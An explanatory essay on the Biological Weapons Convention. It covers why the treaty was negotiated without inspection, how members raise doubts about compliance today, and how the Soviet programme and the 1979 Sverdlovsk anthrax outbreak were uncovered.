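# The Biological Weapons Convention's reliance on assurances, and the evidence needed to judge whether states will defect

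## What does the Biological Weapons Convention forbid, and why does it have no verification?

The Biological Weapons Convention is an international treaty that bans biological weapons and the equipment for spreading them. Biological weapons are disease-causing organisms and toxins (poisons that living things produce) intended for hostile use. The treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, after 22 states had joined. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research organisation in Washington, describes it as the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole class of weapon. Nearly every state now belongs. *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lele, 2025) reports that Kiribati became the 189th member in May 2025, and NTI's status table, which it stopped updating in April 2026, counts 190 members.

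The treaty has no inspectorate. Its members have agreed to exchange yearly reports, and they may consult one another about doubts or take a complaint to the UN Security Council. Beyond that, each government relies mostly on the others' assurances.

A government that means to keep the treaty will declare that it complies, and so will a government with a secret weapons programme, because admitting the programme would defeat the secrecy. The declaration by itself therefore does little to tell the two governments apart. It is fair to ask anyone who is sure that a state will cheat, or sure that it will not, what else they are relying on.

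### Article I and the test of purpose

In Article I, the convention's central provision, members promise not to make, keep or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins of "types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Peaceful purposes include preventing disease and protecting people against an attack, so vaccine research and defensive work remain legal. Article I also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in war.

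The treaty gave members nine months from its entry into force to destroy any banned items they held or turn them to peaceful use, but it appointed nobody to observe this. Members may not pass banned items to anyone or help anyone acquire them, and they must enforce the ban on their own territory. They keep the right to trade materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. A member may leave on three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

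Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned their use in war, and the American negotiators of 1971 reasoned that a state without such weapons could not use them. In 1996 the members jointly declared that use violates the convention.

The treaty defines what is illegal by purpose rather than by a list of forbidden organisms, a rule that lawyers call the general purpose criterion. An institute may keep a culture to test a vaccine, but keeping the same culture to fill a weapon breaks the treaty. This rule covers a new agent as soon as someone wants it for a weapon. A list would have gone out of date with the first organism its authors had not thought of, and a government could have stayed within the law by choosing an organism that was not on it.

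Compliance with Article I is hard to check because it depends on what people intend, which an observer can't see directly. An observer checking a limit on missile launchers can count them, and a count above the limit more or less settles the matter. Article I's wording about types and quantities helps a little, because an amount far beyond what any vaccine maker could want suggests but doesn't prove another purpose. Judging whether an amount is suspicious also takes a good idea of what the legitimate work would need.

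Biology is dual use, meaning the same knowledge, equipment and materials can serve both peaceful and military purposes. NTI observes that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the potential to make biological weapons. Rissanen's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the drafters wrote the peaceful exemptions into Article I because the things they were banning had legitimate uses.

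Defensive research makes the dual-use problem worse, because defenders have to study how an attack would work. When President Richard Nixon gave up the American offensive programme in 1969, his written decision restricted future work to defence, but it did not rule out research into offensive uses where defence required it, as Wampler (2001) points out in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. A foreign observer who saw that research would have had no good way of knowing that the American explanation for it was true. Dual use therefore allows a weapons programme to pass for a medical or defensive one, and can also lead a suspicious neighbour to mistake a defensive programme for a weapons programme.

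### Four terms

Discussions of the treaty often run together several things that it helps to keep apart.

An assurance is a state's own statement or pledge that it complies, with no independent check. Nixon gave one on 25 November 1969, when he promised that the United States would "confine its biological research to defensive measures". The text is in the Meselson Archive, which holds the papers of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had pressed the government to give up biological weapons.

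Monitoring means collecting information about what a treaty partner does. Nixon's decision of the same day left the director of the Central Intelligence Agency responsible for tracking other countries' biological warfare capabilities. A government can do this kind of monitoring without anyone's consent and keep the results to itself.

Verification goes a step further by using agreed or national procedures to gather evidence of compliance and then judge it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the nearest example, since its members must declare their relevant facilities and admit international inspectors. Dando and Whitby (2025) think an effective biological treaty would probably need similar declarations, visits and inspections, although they do not expect them soon.

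Defection means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep it. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 but secretly kept running a large offensive programme, which President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992.

### How inspection dropped out

The Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons in war but left states free to own them. Some governments joined on the condition that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it first. For these governments the Protocol was in effect a promise not to use biological weapons first, which gave them a reason to keep a stock for retaliation. The United States had not ratified the Protocol.

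In the 1960s diplomats usually treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. Britain proposed separating them in a 1968 working paper, and in 1969 it submitted a full draft treaty on biological weapons to the disarmament conference in Geneva. According to Rissanen, that draft already contained the language about types and quantities, a duty to help any member attacked with biological weapons, and a mechanism for complaints and investigation. Investigations would follow a complaint, and the draft did not provide for regular inspections. The negotiators of 1971 therefore did not bargain away this stronger form of verification, which had been missing since the first draft.

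James Leonard, who led the American delegation, recalled that most delegations received the proposal coldly. A decision that came out of a separate policy review in Washington made them more receptive. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for the review of chemical and biological weapons policy in April 1969, partly because he expected public criticism of the programmes to grow. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered it at the end of May. Summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department collection of the papers, show that the review went through several months of delay and an argument over how to group the issues before the National Security Council took it up in November.

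According to Wampler's summary, the options paper that reached the council left open whether the United States should keep a lethal biological capability, weapons that incapacitate without killing, or only a research programme. On 25 November Nixon chose defensive research alone. He renounced all forms of biological warfare, ordered plans for disposing of the stocks, and endorsed the aims of the British draft. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970.

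The Soviet Union still objected to the British approach. Its diplomats argued that the Geneva Protocol and the UN General Assembly had always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together, and that a treaty on biological weapons alone might speed up the chemical arms race. Many non-aligned countries agreed. Then on 30 March 1971 the Soviet government reversed itself. Its representative in Geneva submitted the *Communist Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971) on behalf of nine governments, including those of the Ukrainian and Byelorussian republics, which were part of the Soviet Union. The draft covered only biological weapons and toxins, and it adopted most of the important ideas in the British text.

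That spring, Kissinger told Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification. Both relied on complaints and on investigation by United Nations bodies. The American side would negotiate on the basis of the Soviet draft, but it wanted a standard withdrawal clause and a line in the preamble making clear that the treaty should rule out use. Above all, it meant to "reject firmly" some Soviet clauses which implied that the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. Secretary of State William Rogers, whose memorandum Kissinger attached, worried that the tear gas question might hold up the talks. Neither man proposed asking for inspection.

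On 5 August 1971, the United States submitted a draft convention in Geneva, and the Soviet Union and six allies submitted another. The two were identical apart from the title, according to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). The next day, Senator Edmund Muskie, who chaired the Senate's arms control subcommittee, welcomed the draft and drew his colleagues' attention to the article that obliges members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons (Muskie, *Ban on Biological Weapons*, 1971). The Geneva body, by then called the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1971), annexed the draft to its yearly report to the General Assembly. The General Assembly commended the text, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972.

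### Why the United States accepted a treaty it could not check

Kissinger summarized most of the American reasoning: on-site verification could be effective only if it were extraordinarily intrusive, "to us as well as to the USSR", and biological weapons had "questionable utility". He reported that all the agencies therefore considered the complaint procedures "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons".

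The "hence" depends on the claim that the weapons were not worth much, since the only attainable check may still be inadequate. If that claim is right, a hidden Soviet stock would not be worth much either, and a weak check carries little risk.

American officials had reasons to believe it. Meselson had given Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, studies that described the weapons as high-risk and of limited use. A panel of the president's science advisers had recommended that the country renounce them and destroy the stockpile. When Nixon announced the decision, he spoke of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which would make a weapon less attractive to commanders.

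Not everyone thought biological weapons had little military value. According to a National Defense University history, American doctrine before 1969 was to use the lethal stockpile to deter a biological attack by threatening to retaliate in kind, and to retaliate if deterrence failed. In 1964 a retired general who had run the American programme claimed publicly that biological weapons could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The judgement of low value was also based on American needs, so it was a reason to expect Soviet compliance only if Soviet planners had reached the same conclusion. Officials in Washington had some reason to wonder whether they had, since the 1969 options paper included a section on the Soviet programmes. The judgement helps explain why the United States was relaxed about cheating, but it was a much weaker reason to think cheating was unlikely.

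Second, the United States had already decided to disarm. Kissinger and Rogers both wrote that the treaty would bind other countries to a policy Washington had adopted on its own. From Washington's point of view, the choice in 1971 was between an unverified treaty and no treaty, and the American weapons would be destroyed either way. The treaty would at least commit the Soviet Union not to build biological weapons, which it would otherwise be free to do.

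The unverified treaty is better in that comparison unless signing it does harm of its own. Signing might have made Americans watch less closely, or kept them bound by the treaty if the Soviet government turned out to be cheating. Nixon's 1969 decision addressed the first danger, at least on paper, by keeping the intelligence agencies at work, and the treaty's withdrawal clause addressed the second.

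This seems the best of the four explanations that historians and commentators usually offer, at least for why nobody in Washington insisted on inspection. It implies that officials could support the treaty whether they were sure the Soviet Union would comply or sure it would cheat, so American acceptance is poor evidence that Americans trusted the Soviet pledge. It does not explain why the United States had disarmed in the first place. The reasons for that were the low value of the weapons and the public criticism that had worried Laird.

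The third explanation is nuclear deterrence. On this view, a country that can answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons does not need biological weapons to deter one. This fits the events reasonably well, since the stockpile had served as a deterrent and a government that gives up one deterrent presumably thinks it has another. But Kissinger did not use this argument when he explained to Nixon why complaint procedures would be enough, so it is better treated as background to the 1969 decision than as a documented reason for doing without inspectors in 1971. Deterrence also covers only part of the problem, because a nuclear threat may discourage an open attack by a known enemy but has much less force against a stockpile nobody has found or a disease outbreak nobody can trace.

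It was reasonable to believe that the Soviet government would have refused inspection. Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors on their territory for years, and disagreement over inspection was one reason the 1963 nuclear test ban did not cover underground explosions. The word "attainable" in Kissinger's sentence presumably refers to this expected refusal. But the American list of demands did not test the Soviet position. As the phrase "to us as well as to the USSR" indicates, American officials did not want foreign inspectors in their laboratories any more than Soviet officials did, so Washington shares responsibility for the lack of inspection.

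The same administration's approach to chemical weapons offers a rough test of these explanations. In 1972 Nixon ordered a review of the American position on a chemical treaty, with a focus on methods of verification, how well they worked and whether the United States could accept them. Later summaries by the Office of the Historian record that Kissinger, reading about an option to ban production and transfer, wrote "How could we monitor?" in the margin, and that his staff prepared an answer. The Soviet government still disliked inspectors. If expecting a Soviet refusal had been enough to stop the administration from considering verification, it should have done so here too.

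Verification became a serious question for chemical weapons because the United States still had them and some of its officials wanted to keep them. The president's science adviser urged the government to retain the ability to retaliate with them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred limiting stockpiles to abolishing them, which suggests they wanted any treaty to spare at least part of the existing stocks. The comparison doesn't show whether the low value of biological weapons or the disarmament already under way mattered more, because chemical weapons differed on both points.

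The White House taping system was running on the day of the signing, but two logs from that day's tape cannot confirm the contemptuous remarks that Nixon is supposed to have made about the convention in private. Writers who think the Americans never took the convention seriously cite these remarks. *Conversation No. 705-13* (Miller Center, 1972) includes a subject log of 22 minutes that Nixon spent with Kissinger in the Oval Office just after midday. It lists the signing ceremony several times, once with the single word "Value" beneath it. Most of the other entries concern subjects such as Vietnam and the coming summit in Moscow. The Nixon Library's (2024) log of a later conversation on the same tape also lists the ceremony and its timing. The logs show that Nixon and Kissinger discussed the treaty, and perhaps what it was worth, but they record only topics, not what was said.

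Other evidence about Nixon's attitude is mixed. Neither he nor Kissinger mentioned the 1969 decision in his memoirs, which suggests that they did not consider it very important. However, the Office of the Historian's *Note on Sources* says that Nixon usually left arms control to others, but that the White House did get involved in chemical and biological weapons. Nixon certainly saw the decision's political use. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger brief the White House staff to stress that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it. Even an authenticated contemptuous remark by Nixon would add little to Kissinger's memorandum, which already shows that the government accepted weak procedures because it thought little was at stake.

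Nixon's public assurance that the United States would give up biological weapons turned out to be partly false. In 1975, the year the convention took effect, a Senate committee under Frank Church found that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler suggests that revelations of this kind, together with a defensive programme that left room for studying offensive uses, led people in the Soviet Union to suspect that the United States had never given up its weapons. They were wrong about the programme as a whole, but Soviet officials had no inspectors who could have told them how small the exception was.

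## How are doubts about compliance handled today?

A government that suspects another member of cheating can raise its doubts through several procedures, none of which starts with an inspection. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), Filippa Lentzos's study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces the oldest of them to the British draft of 1969. British officials did not believe a biological weapons ban could be verified in the usual sense, so they proposed substitutes. The United States and the Soviet Union weakened these considerably when they negotiated the final text.

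### National laws and voluntary visits

Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its own territory, normally by passing a law that applies to the people and companies under its control. This helps with worries about terrorist groups or rogue scientists, but not about the government itself. A state that doubts another's compliance can read its law and ask how officials enforce it, but a government with a secret weapons programme can pass the same law.

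Some members have volunteered more. Canada published an assessment of its own legislation in 2012, and Switzerland, the Czech Republic and France did the same. France, the Benelux countries and Morocco later held peer reviews, in which foreign officials looked at how the hosts carry out the treaty. Several countries have also opened laboratories to foreign visitors. In 2016 Germany let 20 international experts into the army's Institute of Microbiology in Munich, and in 2018 Georgia invited a team to the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Tbilisi. Both teams reported that what they saw was consistent with peaceful purposes.

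The visitors to Munich and Tbilisi saw the buildings for themselves, which readers of a written statement cannot do. But the hosts chose the sites, and finding nothing wrong at one laboratory is little evidence about the rest of a country. The governments that volunteer also tend not to be the ones that others worry about most. None of the four countries that the United States currently accuses is among the hosts in Lentzos's account.

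### Asking the other government

Under Article V, members promise to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Two governments can consult in private, so nobody has a reliable count of these consultations, but Lentzos thinks those about serious doubts are rare.

Portside's *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed, Researchers Say*, a repost of a 2025 article in *Science*, describes a failed American attempt to raise concerns directly with China. In 2019, Defense Department officials asked their Chinese counterparts about experiments with marine neurotoxins in military laboratories. A former official said that earlier talks about risky research had gone well, but this time the Chinese side accused the United States of running its own biological weapons programmes and broke off the talks. The following year, Chinese officials alleged that the US Army had released the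 COVID-19 virus in Asia, which the United States denied.

The Americans could not conclude much from this response. A government hiding a violation would want to end the conversation, but so might one that resented the accusation or did not want foreigners asking about legitimate military research.

A government that wants a wider audience for its doubts can request a consultative meeting open to all members. The treaty does not mention these meetings. At the first review conference in 1980, Sweden proposed a consultative committee to establish the facts before the Security Council considered the politics. Other governments resisted, and Sweden secured only the right of any member to request a meeting "at expert level" to discuss a problem.

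Cuba was the first to use this right. In December 1996 an insect pest, *Thrips palmi*, ravaged the potato crop in Matanzas province. The Cuban government accused the United States of biological aggression, and the members met in 1997 to hear the case. According to UNIDIR, both governments and many of the other delegations were satisfied with how the meeting went. It was a modest diplomatic success, because a small country had made a serious charge against a powerful one and received a hearing. But the meeting did not settle whether the accusation was true, so members who were unsure about the United States beforehand probably remained unsure.

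Russia requested the second meeting in June 2022, four months after invading Ukraine. It claimed that Ukraine and the United States were running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories that received American money. The two governments replied that the laboratories worked on public health. The members met in Geneva that summer and finished in September without agreeing on a finding. Russia declared that its questions remained unanswered.

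Any member can get a hearing this way, but the meeting works by consensus and includes the accused state, which can therefore block any joint conclusion that it cheated. An accuser can likewise refuse to accept that it was wrong.

### Complaining to the Security Council

Article VI allows a member that finds another in breach to complain to the UN Security Council, and it obliges all members to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Under the British draft, the Secretary-General would have investigated complaints that a state had used biological weapons and reported to the Council. In the final text, only the Council can start an investigation. Its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can therefore veto an inquiry into themselves or their allies.

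For decades governments seem to have thought it hopeless to complain to the UN Security Council. The United States suspected that a Soviet weapons facility had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but it never lodged a complaint, probably because the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation. As of 2019, when Lentzos was writing, nobody had asked the Council to investigate a breach.

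In October 2022 Russia became the first state to take a complaint under the Convention to the UN Security Council, over its claims about Ukrainian laboratories. It proposed a commission of investigation made up of the Council's 15 members. A UN disarmament official told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programmes in Ukraine, but had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the commission, the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even without the vetoes.

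The vote is mild evidence against the Russian claims, since ten governments with no direct part in the dispute heard the case and did not think it worth supporting. But governments had other reasons to abstain, including their views of the war and of Russia's motives. The investigation Russia proposed might not have helped much, because both Russia and the United States would have sat on the commission and probably would not have agreed on a report.

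Russia could veto a UN Security Council investigation of its conduct, even if another government's suspicion were well founded. Help for victims under Article VII of the treaty also depends on the Council, which must first decide that a violation has put the member in danger.

### Investigating an attack

If somebody appears to have used a biological weapon, the UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate at the request of any UN member, without a Security Council vote. The General Assembly approved the rules for these investigations in 1990, and experts updated the technical appendices in 2007. The mechanism is separate from the convention, but the convention's members have repeatedly endorsed it for investigating alleged use.

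It covers use and not possession. A government that merely believes its neighbour has a hidden stockpile cannot invoke it.

The mechanism has been used for chemical weapons. In 2013 UN investigators confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin in Syria, though their mandate did not extend to saying who used it. As of 2019, according to UNIDIR, no Secretary-General had used the mechanism for a biological incident, and Lentzos expected considerable logistical, technical and political difficulties if one tried. Investigators who reach the site can take samples and talk to patients and doctors, so the mechanism could produce better evidence than any other international procedure. But they need permission to enter the country, which a government will presumably give if it thinks it is the victim of an attack but may refuse if its own secret work may have caused the outbreak.

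In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked the Secretary-General to organise a review of the mechanism's rules, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The rules are more than 35 years old and may well need updating. However, the mechanism is the only international route to an investigation that no permanent member of the Security Council can veto, and governments that dislike this feature could use a review to try to remove it.

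### The yearly returns

The procedures described so far all need somebody to raise a doubt. The confidence-building measures are supposed to work the rest of the time. They are yearly information returns, which members agreed in 1986 to exchange as a compromise after some had called for legally binding verification. Members expanded the forms in 1991 and simplified them in 2011.

Each government fills in six forms. They cover its biodefence programme, its maximum-containment laboratories (which handle the most dangerous organisms), its vaccine factories, relevant laws, scientific publications and any unusual outbreaks of disease. The government should also say whether it ever had an offensive programme.

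Filing an annual return is a political commitment rather than a legal duty, and until 2018 fewer than half of the members did it in any year. Participation has since improved. CBW Events' *Slow reading* (2025), one of Richard Guthrie's daily reports from the convention's meetings, gives a total of 117 returns for 2025 by 9 December, the sixth annual record in a row. That is a little over 60 per cent of the membership, so more than 70 states had not filed.

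Only some states make their confidence-building measure (CBM) returns public. By the 2016 review conference, 30 states had published theirs, and 18 of those returns included information about biodefence. More states have published returns since then. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page lists which states have filed, but the public can open a return only if the state has agreed to publish it.

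Nobody has the job of checking whether the returns are true. The Implementation Support Unit, the convention's small secretariat in Geneva, collects and circulates them. *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025) lists the unit's staff at that December's meeting as a chief, four other officers and an intern. A staff of that size could not investigate the world's laboratories even if it had the authority. That same month, delegates were negotiating a text that gave the unit extra tasks without extra money. The text came from a working group that members set up in 2022 to strengthen the convention, and whose seven topics include compliance and verification, according to *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025).

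China's case shows how much difference an inspectorate makes. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* records that China declared a former chemical weapons programme in 1997 and that, by 2024, international inspectors had carried out more than 500 inspections to confirm that it was gone. China also states that it has never had an active biological weapons programme, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so other governments can check that statement only against China's yearly returns and whatever they can find out themselves.

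A return is still an assurance. Judging by the four countries that worry the United States, an observer can learn very little about a state's compliance from whether it files regularly. China has filed every year since 1989, and Russia files regularly. Iran has filed twice since 2011, and North Korea filed once, in 1990, to say it had nothing to report.

The contents of the returns can be more useful, because a detailed statement is easier to prove false than a general promise. The U.S. State Department (2025) says that Russia's returns have never disclosed any of its defence ministry's biological sites, and that China's have never mentioned two sites where the department believes China once produced biological weapons. But an omission is suspicious only to someone who knows about the site from another source. Governments also leave things out through carelessness, or because they regard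 defensive military work as secret.

### What governments find out for themselves

In practice, each member judges the others' compliance using its own resources. A few governments have satellites, intercepted communications and informants. Most members have nothing comparable and must rely on open sources or on what better-equipped governments tell them.

The United States publishes its conclusions about whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The law requires the president to report to Congress on this by 15 April each year (PolicyRisk, *Annual Report to Congress*). The U.S. State Department (2024) says it prepares the report from evidence supplied by the intelligence agencies, and that the Director of National Intelligence must concur. The public version contains what officials feel able to release, and the supporting intelligence mostly stays secret.

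The April 2025 edition of the U.S. State Department's compliance report, which covers 2024, accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking the convention. The department "assesses" that Russia maintains an offensive biological warfare programme. It believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it and has since developed it further. The public evidence includes the renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists worked on viral weapons, and a Russian law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. The department also assesses that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level" offensive programme and has had some biological weapons capability since at least the 1960s.

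The findings on China and Iran are less certain. China's military medical institutions have carried out toxin research that "raises concerns" about compliance. The department assesses that China continued an offensive programme after joining the treaty in 1984, until at least the late 1980s. It says it lacks the information to determine whether China ever eliminated the programme. The department judges that Iran has not given up its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and could use legitimate research to produce weapons if its leaders demanded it. But the department does not know whether those leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open, and it admits that it has trouble telling some permitted Iranian work from prohibited work.

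The department's definition helps explain the difference. It counts activity as a biological warfare programme only if the country's leadership has approved an effort to acquire or keep such weapons for possible use. No amount of suspicious research is enough by itself. This is a sensible way to apply a treaty that bans activities according to their purpose. But it makes the most serious findings depend on evidence of what leaders have decided, which is the kind intelligence agencies are least willing to publish.

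The report does not give a probability or level of confidence for any of these biological findings. A reader can see that the department is surer about Russia than about Iran, but not whether "assesses" means 75 per cent or 99 per cent. Andrew Weber, who used to run American programmes for dismantling such weapons, told *Science* that there was "no uncertainty" in the previous year's finding that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes. He said the public report shows only a small part of the intelligence. He may be right, and he is better placed to know than most people, but outsiders can't check the unpublished intelligence that would justify his confidence.

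The public evidence alone does not justify it. Satellite pictures from 2024 show extensive building at Sergiyev Posad, including what appears to be a high-containment laboratory. Such a laboratory is dual use, and the Russian government says it is modernising the site to develop defences. Russia's history of deception and its continuing secrecy are good reasons to doubt that explanation, but they do not show what happens inside the new buildings. Lentzos wrote in 2019 that no independently verified public report showed that any state was maintaining an offensive programme.

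The American record of judging compliance is mixed. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes the first yearly report, from 1984, in which the United States accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological programme and of involvement in the use of toxin weapons. Yeltsin confirmed the first charge in 1992. The second was probably wrong. It rested partly on yellow spots that refugees in South-East Asia described as a poison, and Meselson and other scientists later argued that these were bee droppings. A member that relies on the judgement of American agencies therefore needs to know the evidence behind each finding.

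Among the other accused governments, China says that it complies. Iran stated in earlier returns that it had no biodefence programme but had done "some defensive studies" on detection, protection and treatment. North Korea's defence ministry made its own accusation in September 2026, claiming that the United States and South Korea were preparing for the possible use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons against it, according to Sputnik Brasil's *EUA se preparam para usar armas de destruição em massa* (2026). The denials, like other assurances, do little to distinguish states that violate the convention from those that comply.

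The American government held no talks with Russia or Iran about biological weapons in 2024, even though it is convinced that Russia is violating the treaty. It could request a consultative meeting, which no one could veto. But American officials would have to reveal some of their intelligence to Russian diplomats, among others, with no prospect of an agreed verdict. They have preferred sanctions, which they can impose without anyone's agreement. In 2024 they sanctioned three Russian government bodies and four companies for links to chemical and biological weapons programmes.

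### What each procedure yields, and who can block it

An outside investigator can lawfully enter a suspected laboratory only if the government responsible for it agrees, or if at least nine members of the Security Council vote for an investigation and no permanent member votes against. National intelligence is the exception in the table below because it does not depend on the accused government's consent. It is also the evidence that other parties to the convention have the least chance to examine.

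| Procedure | What a doubtful government gets | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| National laws (Article IV) | Legal texts and some record of enforcement | Each government decides what to pass and enforce |
| Voluntary visit | Experts' observations of one site | The host, by inviting nobody |
| Private consultation (Article V) | The other government's explanation | The other government, by refusing to talk |
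| Consultative meeting (Article V) | Both sides' arguments and the reactions of other members | No member can veto the meeting, but any member can block an agreed finding |
| Complaint to the Security Council (Article VI) | An investigation, if the Council orders one | Any permanent member, or any seven members that withhold their votes |
| Secretary-General's investigation | Samples, interviews and an expert report, for alleged use only | No member has a veto, but the state that controls the site can refuse entry |
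| Yearly return | The state's own description of its laboratories and past programmes | The state, by not filing or by leaving things out |
| National intelligence | Information that the accused did not choose to provide, most of it secret | Nobody, although the accused can try to hide its activities |

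## What did the Soviet Union and South Africa do behind their assurances?

The Soviet Union and South Africa both ran secret biological weapons programmes while they belonged to the convention. American officials suspected the Soviet Union for about ten years before they had good evidence. Hardly anyone abroad seems to have suspected South Africa until its programme was nearly over.

### The Soviet programme after 1972

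The Soviet government had worked on biological weapons since 1928. The convention required it to stop, but it expanded the work instead. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before Soviet diplomats signed the treaty. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971, because the records are still secret. The two men wrote a history of the programme together, much of it based on interviews with former Soviet scientists. The programme became a violation in March 1975, when the treaty took effect, and lasted at least another 17 years.

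The 15th Directorate of the General Staff ran the military side of the Soviet programme, which included research institutes and a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. In 1973 the government added Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian producer of medical goods. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* says many of its plants did make medicines and veterinary products, some for export. But the defence ministry paid for Biopreparat, supervised it and supplied most of its staff. The ministries of agriculture and health also took part, as did five institutes of the Academy of Sciences.

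Smithson, who has interviewed more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists, estimates that the programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 people. Roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the 15th Directorate and 10,000 for the agriculture ministry. Much of this comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992 and published a memoir. Wellerstein (2012), who heard Leitenberg speak, reports in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* that Leitenberg warned that some of what Alibek says is right and some is not. The number of facilities is more reliable than the number of staff because Leitenberg also gives it.

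The Soviet Union kept stocks of biological agents, but it relied more on being able to make them quickly. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight factories that could have started large-scale production within a year if the leadership expected a major war. In peacetime, a visitor could not have learned from the equipment alone that these factories were meant to produce agents when ordered.

Most of the staff did not know everything about the programme either. Scientists received clearance in stages. At the second stage, the authorities told them that their research would help defend the country against an American weapons programme. They learned that the work was offensive only at the third. By Wellerstein's account, just four senior people in the Soviet government knew everything in the time of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. Many of the officials who told foreigners that the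 Soviet Union complied therefore probably believed it, so being good at detecting lies would not have helped a diplomat much.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

Before 1979, an outsider who was certain that the Soviet Union was cheating would have been right, but would have had very little evidence. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quotes their view that American intelligence on the program in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value".

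In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. People can catch it from infected meat, through the skin, or by breathing in spores. After reports reached the Western press early in 1980, Soviet journals said the victims had eaten contaminated meat or touched sick animals. American agencies believed spores had escaped from a military microbiology facility in the city.

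The Soviet explanation had some basis in fact. Anthrax had occurred in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and animals south of the city had died of it that spring. Local officials had put up posters warning people about uninspected meat and stopped vehicles on the roads into the city to confiscate and burn any they found.

The CIA asked Meselson, the Harvard biologist, to help assess the outbreak, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. Meselson asked Soviet officials to let independent scientists visit Sverdlovsk. They refused at first, but in 1986 they invited him to Moscow to talk to doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. Two of these doctors came to the United States in 1988 and described 96 cases, 79 from eating meat and 17 from skin contact. They said all 64 deaths were in the first group. Meselson and three other scientists who heard them thought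 the doctors had made "a plausible case", but wanted more evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of infection.

They were right to ask for more, and "plausible" was probably too strong a word. The doctors' figures were detailed, but they were the Soviet state's own account, and outsiders could not check them. Soviet officials could have settled the matter by letting scientists into the city. Their reluctance was some evidence against them, though less than it would have been from a more open government, because they routinely kept foreigners away from military areas. A careful outsider in 1988 could have suspected an accident but not been sure. Even proof of an accident would not have proved a violation, because the laboratory might have been working on vaccines.

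### Mapping the victims

Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and returned in August 1993. Local medical officials said the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. They started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, and compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with survivors and with relatives and friends of the dead to find out where the victims had been before they fell ill. The team identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

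The investigators knew the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Beyond the city, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Bad meat would have caused cases wherever it was sold and cooked, and it is hard to see how that could have produced this pattern.

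The team worked out the date from five patients who neither lived nor worked in the area but had attended reserve training at an army base inside the strip. Their classes began on Monday 2 April, and they went home every evening. Weather records from the city's airport show that the wind blew from the north, along the strip, for most of that Monday but seldom did so again that month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later.

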